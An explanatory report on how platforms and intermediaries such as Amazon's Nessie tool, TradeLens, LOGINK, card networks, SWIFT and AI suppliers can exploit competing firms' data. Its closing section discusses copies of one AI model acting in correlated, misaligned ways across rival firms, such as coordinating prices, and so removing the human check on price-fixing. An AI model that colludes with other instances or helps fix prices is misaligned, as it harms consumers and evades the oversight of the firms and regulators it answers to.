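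Amazon had noticed in early tests that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". Nessie allegedly predicted how likely the cheapest rival shop was to follow a price increase on a particular product. Amazon then allegedly raised the price where the chance was good and kept the new price if the rival followed.

Rivals often took time to respond, so Amazon risked losing customers in the meantime. According to the FTC, Amazon considered the risk worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20 per cent of the time. A hypothetical product that costs Amazon $16 shows how such a low figure can make sense.

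| Amazon's price | Rival's price | Amazon's daily sales | Amazon's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | 100 | $400 |
| $21 | $20 | 60 | $300 |
| $21 | $21 | 95 | $475 |

Amazon loses $100 on the day it raises the price, and goes back to $20 the next day if the rival doesn't follow. If the rival does follow, Amazon earns an extra $75 a day for as long as the higher price lasts. With a one-in-five chance of success, the average gain is $15 a day, so the attempt is profitable on average if a successful increase lasts at least seven days.

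In the successful case, Amazon's revenue falls from $2,000 to $1,995 a day, but its profit rises. The FTC describes the same pattern in 2015, when Nessie allegedly reduced Amazon's revenue but added $363 million to its profit. For 2016 to 2018, the complaint cites Amazon's own calculation of more than $1 billion in extra profit. In April 2018 alone, customers spent almost $194 million on more than eight million items priced by Nessie.

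Amazon allegedly switched Nessie off during the Christmas season and its Prime Day sales, when the media and shoppers were paying more attention, and ran it more widely afterwards to make up for lost profit. In January 2022 Doug Herrington, who runs Amazon's stores, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic". The FTC says Amazon faces no technical barrier to turning it back on.

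Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle gave Courthouse News a different account, saying Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. He said it ran for a few years on some products but did not work as intended, and Amazon scrapped it. Former employees described how such low prices could happen when Target held a sale. Amazon and others would match Target's prices, then stay at the low price after the sale ended because they were still matching one another, according to GeekWire.

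Both accounts could be true of different products, because a tool that ends an accidental price war can also raise a price that was already profitable. The FTC alleges that Amazon used Nessie on products that were already making money. If the internal profit figures are accurate, it is also hard to see how the tool failed. The court will need to know how many of Nessie's increases merely restored prices that a rival's sale had lowered.

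The alleged Nessie scheme needed only rivals whose software predictably copied Amazon's prices, without any agreement or confidential data. Something similar happened at German petrol stations, where public prices and fast algorithms were apparently enough to weaken competition. A rival could have made Nessie fail by not matching Amazon's price increases, and would have won customers from Amazon by doing so.

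### The FTC's case against Amazon

In the same lawsuit that challenges Nessie, the FTC alleges that Amazon removes sellers' offers from the Buy Box to punish them for charging less on other websites. Amazon's leverage matters more here than its private data, because it can find the lower prices on public websites and few sellers can do without the Buy Box. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the FTC and the states suing with it estimate that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

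Amazon and the FTC answered each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and final replies are due on 23 December. Judge John Chun is scheduled to hear the case in Seattle without a jury from 29 March 2027, but that date could change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have argued over whether to keep it after a California judge called the January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic.

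In a separate 2026 lawsuit, the FTC alleges that Amazon secretly raised the prices that more than a million brands and sellers paid in its advertising auctions. An auctioneer that sees every bid knows how much more each bidder would have paid, so this may be another way to use clients' private information against them.

### TradeLens and its reluctant rivals

Unlike Amazon's sellers, who had few other places to find as many customers, Maersk's competitors could do without TradeLens. TradeLens was meant to solve a real problem. In 2014 Maersk followed a refrigerated shipment from East Africa to Europe and counted nearly 30 people and organisations handling it, with more than 200 exchanges between them. Much of this was on paper, and a missing document could hold up a container for days.

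Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens in 2018. It collected records of events, such as a container's arrival at a port or its loading onto a ship, along with customs forms and other documents. Everyone involved in a shipment could follow it on the same system. IBM built TradeLens on a blockchain, a record that several parties keep together and none can secretly alter.

A blockchain can show whether someone has changed a record, but people still have to decide who should be allowed to read it. A shipping line's records reveal which exporters it serves, how much they send and on which routes. If Maersk learned that a rival carried 200 containers a month for a coffee exporter, its sales staff could try to win that exporter's business. TradeLens restricted each shipment's documents to the parties involved, but competitors had to trust that Maersk could not get around those limits.

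Maersk's rivals also had a reason to stay out even if the firewall was perfect. As more carriers joined, customers would increasingly expect every carrier to use TradeLens, and Maersk would then own part of a system its rivals could not do without. Rolf Habben Jansen, chief executive of the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd, objected in 2018 that an industry platform could not be controlled by Maersk and IBM. IBM's head of TradeLens, Marvin Erdly, acknowledged the problem. "Without that network, we don't have a product", he told the news site CoinDesk that October.

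Maersk and IBM made changes to reassure the other carriers. They dropped their plan for a jointly owned company and worked together under a contract instead. Maersk moved its TradeLens staff into a separate subsidiary, and the two companies set up an advisory board with members from across the industry. The largest carriers that joined could run their own nodes, the computers that store the shared record, so they didn't have to leave all their data with IBM or Maersk.

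The changes helped attract rival carriers, although the platform eventually failed. In 2019 MSC, CMA CGM, Hapag-Lloyd and the Japanese carrier ONE agreed to join, which gave TradeLens five of the world's six largest container lines. The sixth, China's state-owned COSCO, helped build a competing network, in which Hapag-Lloyd also took part. Carriers may be willing to use several systems even if they refuse to depend on one competitor's.

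Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they would close TradeLens, and it went offline in early 2023. Maersk said the platform worked, but "full global industry collaboration" had not happened and TradeLens could not support itself as an independent business.

Distrust of Maersk is only part of the explanation, because most of the big carriers had signed up by then. But carriers could join without supplying complete data or persuading customers to pay. Freight forwarders, which arrange transport for exporters, also had reason to be cautious because Maersk was buying logistics companies that competed with them. Carriers had an alternative in the Digital Container Shipping Association, which Maersk and three rivals founded in 2019. It writes common data standards so that companies can exchange records without a central operator.

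### LOGINK, a platform run by a state

LOGINK, China's National Transportation and Logistics Public Information Platform, grew out of a provincial project in Zhejiang in 2007. A body under the Ministry of Transport runs it. Companies can use it for free to track cargo and exchange shipping documents in a standard format. This helps small freight companies that cannot afford to build separate links to every port and carrier.

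LOGINK combines records from Chinese ports, transport companies and public databases with data from partners abroad. It has exchanged shipping information with ports in Japan and South Korea since the early 2010s. At least 24 ports worldwide have cooperation agreements with it, according to a 2023 advisory from the US Maritime Administration. An agreement may cover only a few kinds of data, such as ships' arrival times, so the number of ports doesn't measure how much data LOGINK can access.

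In a September 2022 brief, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned that cargo records could help Chinese companies learn who supplies their foreign competitors and at what volumes. It said the records could also help the Chinese government find goods that another country can get from only a few places. They might also reveal the US military's movements, because it sends much of its equipment on commercial ships.

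The United States has mainly responded by restricting the use of LOGINK by its ports and military suppliers. A December 2023 defence law restricted Pentagon contracts with companies that share data with the platform, and barred ports that receive certain federal grants from using it. In February 2025 the US Trade Representative proposed limiting LOGINK's access to American shipping data generally.

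These restrictions can't stop China from collecting data on its own trade. When a container travels from Shanghai to Los Angeles, the port and customs office in Shanghai have records of it whatever software Los Angeles uses. Because China already has extensive information about its own trade, LOGINK adds the most information when it covers cargo that never passes through China, such as a shipment from Brazil to Rotterdam. Ports outside China and the United States therefore matter more than American ports alone, and US law has little direct control over them.

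There appears to be no public evidence that China has used LOGINK's data to help a company against a foreign rival, cut off a supplier or track military cargo. The Commission's brief is about what the platform could make possible. Secret use would be hard to detect, because a Chinese company that won a contract with the help of a competitor's cargo records would look much like one that made a better offer. This makes it reasonable to limit access before anyone proves misuse, but it isn't evidence that misuse has happened. Governments can use financial networks in similar ways, and they have a much longer record of doing so.

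### AI agents in freight

AI agents now handle freight for many competing companies at once. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest freight brokers in North America, said in 2025 that its agents had performed more than three million shipping tasks, including quoting prices and processing orders. Uber Freight, which manages transport for large companies, introduced more than 30 agents in May 2025. These agents work with real customers and private records, unlike the pricing agents in the simulations.

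A broker buys transport from truckers, sells it to shippers and keeps the difference. It learns what each side will accept. Suppose three competing furniture makers have paid $2,100, $2,300 and $2,400 for the same route, and truckers will drive it for $1,800. An agent with all these records could quote each furniture maker a price close to the most it has paid before. Human brokers can do this too, but an agent could do it for every customer and every route. There appears to be no public evidence that either company's agents set prices this way.

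US law gives the furniture makers some protection. A broker may not disclose details of a shipper's cargo or routes to others without consent if that could harm the shipper or reveal its business to a competitor. The ban covers only disclosure, so it does not clearly stop a broker's own agent from using what it learned from one client's shipments when it quotes to another. Whether the agent may do so depends mainly on contracts, most of which are private. Federal rules also let each party to a brokered shipment inspect the broker's record of it, but brokers have commonly required truckers to waive that right in their contracts.

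### Three operators with different incentives

Amazon has the strongest commercial reason to use its data against the firms it observes, because its retail arm earns money in the same markets. It also has a reason to be careful, since it collects fees from independent sellers and needs their products to attract shoppers, but this restrains Amazon only if sellers can leave. The Commission estimated that Amazon had at least 60 per cent of the market for marketplace services in Germany, France and Spain from 2019, so a seller there who objected to its use of data had no comparable marketplace to move to.

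Like Amazon, Maersk competed with the companies whose data it wanted, but it had to give up some control because those companies could refuse to share it. Each large carrier that stayed out made TradeLens less useful to everyone else, so Maersk's rivals had enough bargaining power to get their own nodes and a more independent structure, which no individual seller could have demanded from Amazon.

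LOGINK's operator doesn't need to sell products, win shipping customers or cover its costs from fees. It therefore lacks the ordinary commercial motive to exploit users' data, but it also has much less to lose if they stop trusting it. TradeLens closed when it could not earn enough from the companies that had joined, whereas China can keep LOGINK running as long as it considers the information or the service worth paying for.

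## Payment networks and what transaction data reveal

Payment companies see sales at far more businesses than Amazon does, but learn less about each sale. Visa handles more than 300 billion payments a year at over 150 million merchants, according to *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Visa researchers. In one proven case of misuse, a bank analyst used card records to predict retailers' results and traded on the predictions. Payment companies now train AI models on the same kind of records, mainly to stop fraud. Governments have used the messaging network that connects the world's banks to track money and to cut banks off from it.

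### What each company learns from one payment

Suppose a customer pays $140 by card for running shoes and socks. The shop sends a request to its processor, a company that handles card payments for many shops. The processor passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the issuing bank, the one that provided the card. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and sends an approval or refusal back along the same route. If the bank's systems are down, Visa can make the decision itself.

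| Who | What it learns about this purchase | Which other purchases it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The items, their prices and the total | Only its own sales |
| Processor | The shop, the total, the time and the card number | Card payments at every shop it serves |
| Card network | The shop, the total, the time and the card number | Payments on its network at every shop |
| Issuing bank | The customer's identity, the shop and the total | Its own customers' card payments at every shop |

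The network generally doesn't need the cardholder's name to process a payment, according to Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice*. The issuing bank has the name but normally sees only the total, not the products, according to a post on Finextra. But Visa's *Global Privacy Notice* (2026) says the company may receive item-level data "in some instances", and Mastercard may collect data on the items purchased for purposes such as fraud prevention and disputes. Its online checkout service may also collect a delivery address and a description of the items, according to Mastercard's *Privacy Notice*.

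A company can learn a lot about competition without knowing what customers bought. If a bank's customers spend 8 per cent less at one shoe chain and 8 per cent more at another, the bank can check whether the same people have switched, whereas each chain has records only of its own sales.

### The analyst who predicted retailers' results

An issuing bank sees only its own customers' payments, but Nan Huang used one bank's records to estimate retailers' sales before they were announced. Huang, a data analyst in the fraud department of Capital One, a large US card issuer, ran thousands of searches of its card records and added up what cardholders had spent at more than 200 retail companies. According to *SEC v. Bonan Huang, et al* (Shwartz, 2017), the appeals court's opinion, he combined these totals with the companies' published results to make his estimates about a month before the companies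 announced their sales.

The method needed only a spreadsheet. Suppose Capital One cards usually account for 2.4 per cent of a chain's sales, and Capital One customers spent $26.4 million there last quarter. Dividing $26.4 million by 0.024 gives estimated total sales of $1.1 billion. If Wall Street analysts expect only $1.05 billion, the share price will probably rise when the chain reports its results.

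Huang argued in court that Capital One's share of sales, which averaged 2.4 per cent across the 226 companies he analysed, was too small to reveal a company's total sales. But a small share can still be a very large sample. At $50 a purchase, a chain with quarterly sales of $1 billion makes 20 million sales, and 2.4 per cent of those is 480,000. Chance alone would typically change a count of that size by only about 0.15 per cent. A change in the bank's share of customers is a more serious problem. If that share rose from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent, Huang's method would overstate the chain's sales by about 4 per cent.

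An expert for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found a statistically significant link between Capital One's data and total revenue at 132 of the 226 companies. Huang's expert replied that a correlation doesn't allow anyone to predict share prices accurately, but Huang's trading results suggest that his estimates were useful. In three years, he made more than 2,000 trades and a net profit of about $1.48 million. His return was 12,929 per cent, which implies that he started with about $11,400.

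A jury found Huang liable for insider trading in January 2016. The court ordered him to pay $13.5 million, according to the SEC (2016). That included $4.4 million for his profitable trades, with nothing deducted for his losses, and a penalty of twice that amount. The appeals court upheld the judgment in April 2017, noting that he had refused to offer another way to calculate his profits. His colleague Bonan Huang, whom the SEC also accused, had agreed to pay more than $4.7 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC (2015).

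Capital One had trained Nan Huang to follow its confidentiality policy, but as a fraud analyst he needed access to card records, and he used that access for something else despite the policy. His searches were unusual because he grouped payments by merchant instead of looking at individual cardholders. There was no evidence that he used any cardholder's personal information, so removing customers' names from the records would not have stopped him.

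### How a model reads payments

Huang counted purchases that people had already made. Visa's researchers train models to predict the next one. TREASURE, the model described by Yeh and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. It takes all the payments made with one card and puts them in order of time.
2. It separates facts that stay the same, such as the issuing bank, from facts that change, such as the merchant and the amount.
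3. It turns each fact into numbers. A merchant becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. Merchants that play a similar part in people's spending tend to get similar lists.
4. It combines the numbers for each payment and treats the payments like words in a sentence. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, then predicts the next payment's merchant, amount and other details.

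One study of a model that predicts a cardholder's next merchant used about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders. The model's first guess was right 14 per cent of the time for the merchant and 43 per cent of the time for the type of merchant.

TREASURE also estimates whether a payment is abnormal for the card, which can be a sign of fraud. In a test on past payments, it did this 111 per cent better than the system Visa was using, on a measure that Visa keeps secret. Visa had not yet fully deployed the model. A version trained only to detect abnormal payments was 96 per cent better than the existing system, so learning to predict people's shopping as well added relatively little.

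Visa Research's *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes another model, which improved on an existing Visa system by about 22 per cent in a different anomaly-detection test. The model used about 400 specially designed indicators as well as the payment history. Simpler versions without those indicators did about 90 per cent worse than the existing system, so a card's history alone is not enough to detect this kind of anomaly.

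Both models are much smaller than language models. A version of TransactionGPT with 56 million parameters predicted the type of the next merchant better than a specially trained version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters. It was also about 300 times faster, which matters when a customer is waiting at the till.

Stripe, a payment processor for online businesses, announced its own model in May 2025. Stripe says it trained the model on tens of billions of transactions. One of the first uses was against card testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers to find those that still work. The share of attacks that Stripe detected rose from 59 to 97 per cent, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. The Stack gives the gain as 64 per cent, which is consistent with those figures, and says it applies to attacks on large businesses.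 The share of attacks missed therefore fell from 41 to 3 per cent. A full assessment of the model would also need to count the legitimate payments it blocks.

### What the models could learn about a merchant

A model trained to predict purchases can learn facts that its developers never gave it. Visa's researchers trained a version of TransactionGPT on restaurant payments without location data. Its top prediction for a customer's next restaurant was in the right US state 84 per cent of the time and in the right city 42 per cent of the time. Restaurants in the same city had similar embeddings because the same people ate at them. A firewall that only removes sensitive fields may therefore leave a model able to infer what those fields contained.

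The same model could help forecast a company's sales. Predictions for individual customers are often wrong, but many of the errors cancel out when the model adds the predictions together. Suppose a million cardholders each have a 1 per cent chance of visiting a chain tomorrow. The expected number of visits is 10,000, and if people decide independently, the actual number will usually be within about 200 of that. A storm or a rival's sale would affect many people at once and make the forecast much less accurate.

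Neither Visa paper tests forecasts of a merchant's total sales, but *CADENCE* (2026) describes a model that forecasts a business's next transactions so that lenders can judge its cash flow. Such forecasts could help a sound business get a loan, but they could also show a lender which businesses are desperate enough to accept a bad loan. Larger models don't always predict much better. *CADENCE* cites PRAGMA, a model from the financial company Revolut. Making PRAGMA a hundred times larger only slightly improved its predictions of whether a subscription payment would recur.

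Contracts and privacy law give merchants limited protection. Visa says it uses personal information on its clients' behalf only as their contracts authorise, but its privacy notice allows it to combine records or remove people's identities for research and analysis. Privacy law mainly protects identifiable people, so it does little to restrict the use of totals for each retailer, which is the kind of data Huang used. Combining several retailers' totals doesn't always hide each one's sales, as Amazon's report on Fortem's car-boot organiser showed.

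Insider trading law is meant to protect investors rather than merchants, so it doesn't fill this gap. Huang broke the law because he traded on valuable confidential information in breach of his duty to his employer. Investment funds, however, can legally buy anonymised card data from companies that have the right to sell it. Whether a payment company may use its records to advise one retailer about another therefore depends largely on its contracts and competition law.

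There appears to be no public evidence that Visa, Mastercard or Stripe has used its records to help one merchant against another. They have less reason to do so than Amazon, because they earn fees from competing shops and don't themselves sell products like shoes or kettles.

### SWIFT and the power of a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks often grow around a few hubs, and that states with authority over those hubs can watch what passes through them (the panopticon effect) and cut others off (the chokepoint effect). US officials' fears about LOGINK involve both powers, but SWIFT is the best-documented example.

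SWIFT is a cooperative in Belgium that carries messages between banks but doesn't hold or move money. When a bank in Cairo pays a customer of a bank in Oslo, the Oslo bank can learn the payer, the recipient and the amount from a SWIFT message. The network links more than 11,000 banks, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy.

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT's data centre in the United States. The records helped it target organisations that funded terrorist groups, according to Lawfare. The programme was secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing intra-European messages in the United States, so the Treasury needed European consent to keep using them. Under a 2010 agreement, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request, and the Treasury may search the data only for terrorism investigations.

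The chokepoint effect became visible in 2012, when SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe. Most of them returned in 2016 after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In November 2018 the United States restored its sanctions and SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, although the EU opposed the sanctions. SWIFT is a Belgian company, but it could not easily ignore the United States because its member banks needed access to dollars.

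In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. It initially spared Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank because European companies needed them to pay for Russian energy, though Sberbank lost access that June. A state will therefore hesitate to cut off banks it depends on, even when it wants to punish them.

A bank disconnected from SWIFT can still send instructions by other means, though this is slower and less convenient. Western governments also froze Russian assets and banned many dealings with Russian banks, so it is hard to tell how much harm losing access to SWIFT did by itself.

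Cutting banks off from SWIFT also encourages countries to build rival networks. Russia began building its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, after politicians first threatened to remove the country from SWIFT. China launched CIPS, a system for payments in yuan, in 2015. Neither has replaced SWIFT, partly because far fewer foreign banks have joined SPFS and many banks that use CIPS still exchange messages over SWIFT. But American and European officials can no longer follow payments through SWIFT once they move to another network, so cutting banks off can reduce how much those officials see.

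Card payments show more clearly how an alternative limits the power of a chokepoint. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, and cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad. The cards still worked inside Russia because the country had moved domestic card payments onto a national system after sanctions in 2014.

### The Justice Department's case against Visa

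The US Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, alleging that it illegally maintains a monopoly over debit card networks and uses its contracts to prevent alternatives from growing. According to the complaint, Visa carries more than 60 per cent of US debit payments and collects over $7 billion a year in fees on them.

The department says Visa charges merchants and banks more if they don't send it most or all of their debit payments. This could keep out a cheaper rival. In a hypothetical example, a shop takes a million debit payments a year, and Visa charges it 12 cents a payment if Visa handles at least 90 per cent of them, and 20 cents otherwise. A rival charges 8 cents but can handle only 300,000 of the payments. Sending those to the rival and the rest to Visa would raise the shop's total bill from $120,000 to $164,000.

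| The shop's choice | Paid to Visa | Paid to the rival | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments through Visa | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| 300,000 payments through the rival | $140,000 | $24,000 | $164,000 |

Even if the rival charged nothing, the shop would pay $20,000 more by using it. The government also alleges that Visa paid technology companies to work with it instead of building competing networks. Visa denies breaking the law and says it is one of many competitors in a growing market. Volume discounts are common and often legal, so whether Visa's broke the law depends largely on how many payments a shop could realistically send through other networks.

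In June 2025 Judge John Koeltl refused to dismiss the case, and it appears not to have gone to trial yet. A separate investor lawsuit over the same debit practices failed in 2026 because the investors had not shown that Visa's alleged concealment caused their losses, according to Law360's *Visa Beats Securities Class Action, For Good*. That ruling did not settle whether the practices were legal.

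Merchants have also sued Visa and Mastercard over the cost of accepting credit cards. A judge gave preliminary approval to a $38 billion settlement in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). Dougherty (2026), in *The Secret Monopoly Making Everything More Expensive*, argues that the settlement would leave the two companies' dominance intact and bring no relief on fees.

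The Justice Department's case is about fees and competition, not how Visa uses transaction data. But contracts that keep payments on Visa's network also keep the payment records there. A rival that handles few payments has less data to train a fraud model on, which makes it harder to match Visa's service. Yeh and colleagues found that TREASURE kept improving as they added data, while the gains from making the model larger shrank.

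### When an AI agent does the shopping

*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the two networks are competing to set the rules for payments by AI agents, while many consumers remain reluctant to let an agent spend their money. The networks want agents to pay with tokens, which stand in for the card number and can limit how an agent uses them. *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that controlling the transaction matters more than controlling the app where the customer makes the request.

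An agent also changes who learns about the purchase. Suppose a customer asks for running shoes under $150, and the agent compares four shops before spending $140 at one of them. The winning shop may learn less than before because the customer never browsed its website. The agent's operator may learn the customer's budget, the prices at all four shops and why the other three lost the sale. Card records contain nothing about sales that did not happen, so this information could be more useful to a competitor than anything Huang had.

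The card network may also learn more, because it needs some record of what the customer authorised, such as a maximum price or a type of product, to check that an agent is following its instructions. How much it receives will depend on the token's design and on what customers agree to share. Visa announced in 2025 that it would also let customers share information about their past spending with an agent, which would give the agent's developer some of the network's data.

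Fraud models will have to adapt as well. TREASURE's training data end in 2022, when people made nearly all purchases themselves. An AI agent that buys from ten unfamiliar shops within a minute could look like a thief with a stolen card. Visa's Pavan HS lists identity and fraud controls among the questions agents raise for merchants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026).

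The stakes may be higher when businesses use agents to buy from one another. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to those who decide what purchasing software may do. An agent that buys leather for several shoe manufacturers could learn what each pays and how much each plans to produce. If the manufacturers all use agents from the same AI company, that company may be able to see all their orders, depending on what its contracts allow it to keep and read.

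## AI suppliers that serve competing companies

Visa and Mastercard compete for card payments, but both advised Anthropic on how to store its business customers' data. A group of security chiefs from rival banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo, also advised on this, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

A company that sells AI models serves rivals because its product is useful to all of them. One bank's programmers might paste in trading code to find an error, while another bank's managers ask for help with a plan to cut loan rates. Companies can also share a supplier without knowing it, because many buy tools from smaller firms that pass requests on to a large AI company. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists "confidential business plans" among the information its customers handle.

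How much an AI supplier can learn about the competing companies it serves depends on what data its servers process, what it keeps or trains on, and what its staff or software can look up later.

### What suppliers process, keep and look up

The servers that run a model process every customer's text. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes how the company encrypts data in transit and in storage. This protects the text from outsiders, but the servers still have to process it unencrypted for the model to answer. Answering a question doesn't change the model's parameters, so after one bank asks about its plans, the model can't use them to answer a second bank unless the supplier has stored them and given the model access.

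Training a model on customers' text would be risky because the model might repeat one bank's plans to another. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid the company to train on what business customers submit or receive. OpenAI says that since March 2023 it has not trained on data sent through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, unless the customer opts in. Customers cannot easily check these promises themselves. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets customers request a confidential copy of an independent audit once a year, but the audit covers security controls.

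Both companies still store a good deal of text. OpenAI keeps logs of most API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and some saved files and conversations until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI generally stores no prompts or replies after it answers.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' storage for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to the models released in November, although eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without storage. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported in June that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule; a ban on training evidently did not reassure its lawyers.

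Some staff at AI suppliers can read stored text. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a July 2026 OpenAI page that limits access to specialised contractors and to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. Anthropic's terms allow access for employees, agents and advisers who need to know.

According to the same page, OpenAI may run any business data through automated classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used". The May 2025 agreement seems narrower. It allows OpenAI to use customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Studying how customers use the service doesn't fit easily under any of these purposes.

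### Software that looks across accounts

The suppliers' safety software may have the widest view across companies. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because a skilled attacker can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests. To catch this, Anthropic says it needs data that "can be correlated across time and accounts". OpenAI is testing a similar system.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed ways to check customers' records for misuse without their staff reading the text. Under Anthropic's new system, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, a bank can keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords, and sends any warnings to the bank. In its own version, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem.

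These are much better protections than a promise that staff won't look. But they restrict people more than software, which still has to read the text. The announcements don't make clear whether the software compares one company's records with another's, which it would need to do to catch an attacker using accounts at several firms. Software that could do that could also, with different instructions, detect that four of five rival retailers were preparing to raise prices. There is no sign that either company has used its software this way, and their contracts appear to forbid it.

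Published usage studies show what suppliers can learn from totals alone. In a 2025 study of millions of Claude conversations, Handa and colleagues found that 37.2 per cent concerned computer and mathematical occupations (cited in Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). Totals this broad reveal nothing about any one company, but a total for a narrow industry could reveal a great deal. If only two airlines used a model for pricing, each could subtract its own use from the total to learn the other's.

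### When the supplier is also a competitor

AI companies increasingly sell finished products as well as models. Annual revenue from Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, grew from $1 million to $100 million in the year or so to the end of 2024, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Anthropic supplied models to Cursor, and in February 2025 it launched a competing tool, Claude Code.

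Anthropic could have noticed this growth from Cursor's spending on Claude, without reading any of Cursor's requests. But the launch is not evidence that Anthropic used private information, because GitHub's rival tool was already earning $400 million a year and anyone could tell that the market was attractive. It is also hard to infer that Amazon used private information, since it could have found its sellers' best products from public rankings.

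The overlap extends beyond coding. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover its own products for financial services, tools for building websites and managing business listings, and agents that can make purchases. A financial-data firm or website builder that uses OpenAI's models may therefore be buying from a competitor.

Anthropic's contracts bar customers from using its models to build a competing product, but no comparable term stops Anthropic from entering a customer's market. Anthropic may not use the customer's confidential text to do so, though it may use information it developed independently. A customer that suspected copying would have to show where the idea came from, and Anthropic would hold most of the evidence.

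Even a customer that won its case might not recover much. Anthropic's terms generally exclude claims for lost profits and cap damages at the customer's fees from the previous 12 months. A start-up that had paid $2 million in that period and lost $50 million of business could recover $2 million at most, and none of it for lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is more generous, because it allows claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality and removes the cap for wilful misconduct.

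### Cutting customers off

A supplier can also hurt a customer without using the customer's data. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, another AI coding tool, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had "less than five days of notice", according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*.

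Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf had offered to pay for everything it used, and could get some Claude capacity from other companies but not enough, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI never acquired Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's team the following month, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the business.

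OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor after SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops the Grok models, bought it for $60 billion. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. This gave Cursor 76 days to prepare, the longest notice its contract provided for. OpenAI's reason differed from Kaplan's. Its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and might misuse OpenAI's technology.

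The State of AI reports that Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, and that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Windsurf had much less to bargain with than Cursor, whose new owner, SpaceX, had its own computing capacity. The consultancy IDC (2026) suggests that the value of this capacity may have influenced Anthropic. If so, Cursor was protected partly because SpaceX had something Anthropic wanted.

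Anthropic's standard terms now entitle a customer to 30 days' notice if Anthropic ends the contract without a specific reason. But Anthropic can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its rules, or that serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes.

### One model working for many firms

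Some researchers worry about the AI itself as well as the company that owns it. If thousands of firms use copies of one model to make decisions, the copies may act alike even when nobody at the supplier intends it.

Researchers at Anthropic think people could gradually lose influence as institutions rely more on AI agents. They say today's institutions rest on "assumptions about the sufficiency of oversight at human speed". They expect some institutions to become "agent-only" where agents are faster or cheaper than people, and think interactions between agents could soon outnumber those involving people. They stress that they are uncertain what this would look like at scale.

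Employees are a check on anticompetitive behaviour by their employers. A plan to fix prices needs the cooperation of many people at several companies, and any of them can refuse or report it. If copies of one model did the work instead, a single flaw could remove that check at every company at once. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misaligned behaviour "might dangerously correlate across instances" (separate running copies of a model), and that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

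The copies work in separate sessions, so a copy negotiating for one shoe manufacturer normally can't read what another copy is doing for a rival. This is a strong reason to doubt that a model would pass on secrets, but a weaker reason to doubt that its copies would behave in correlated ways, which doesn't require communication. In the pricing experiments, for example, every copy of a model opened with the same price.

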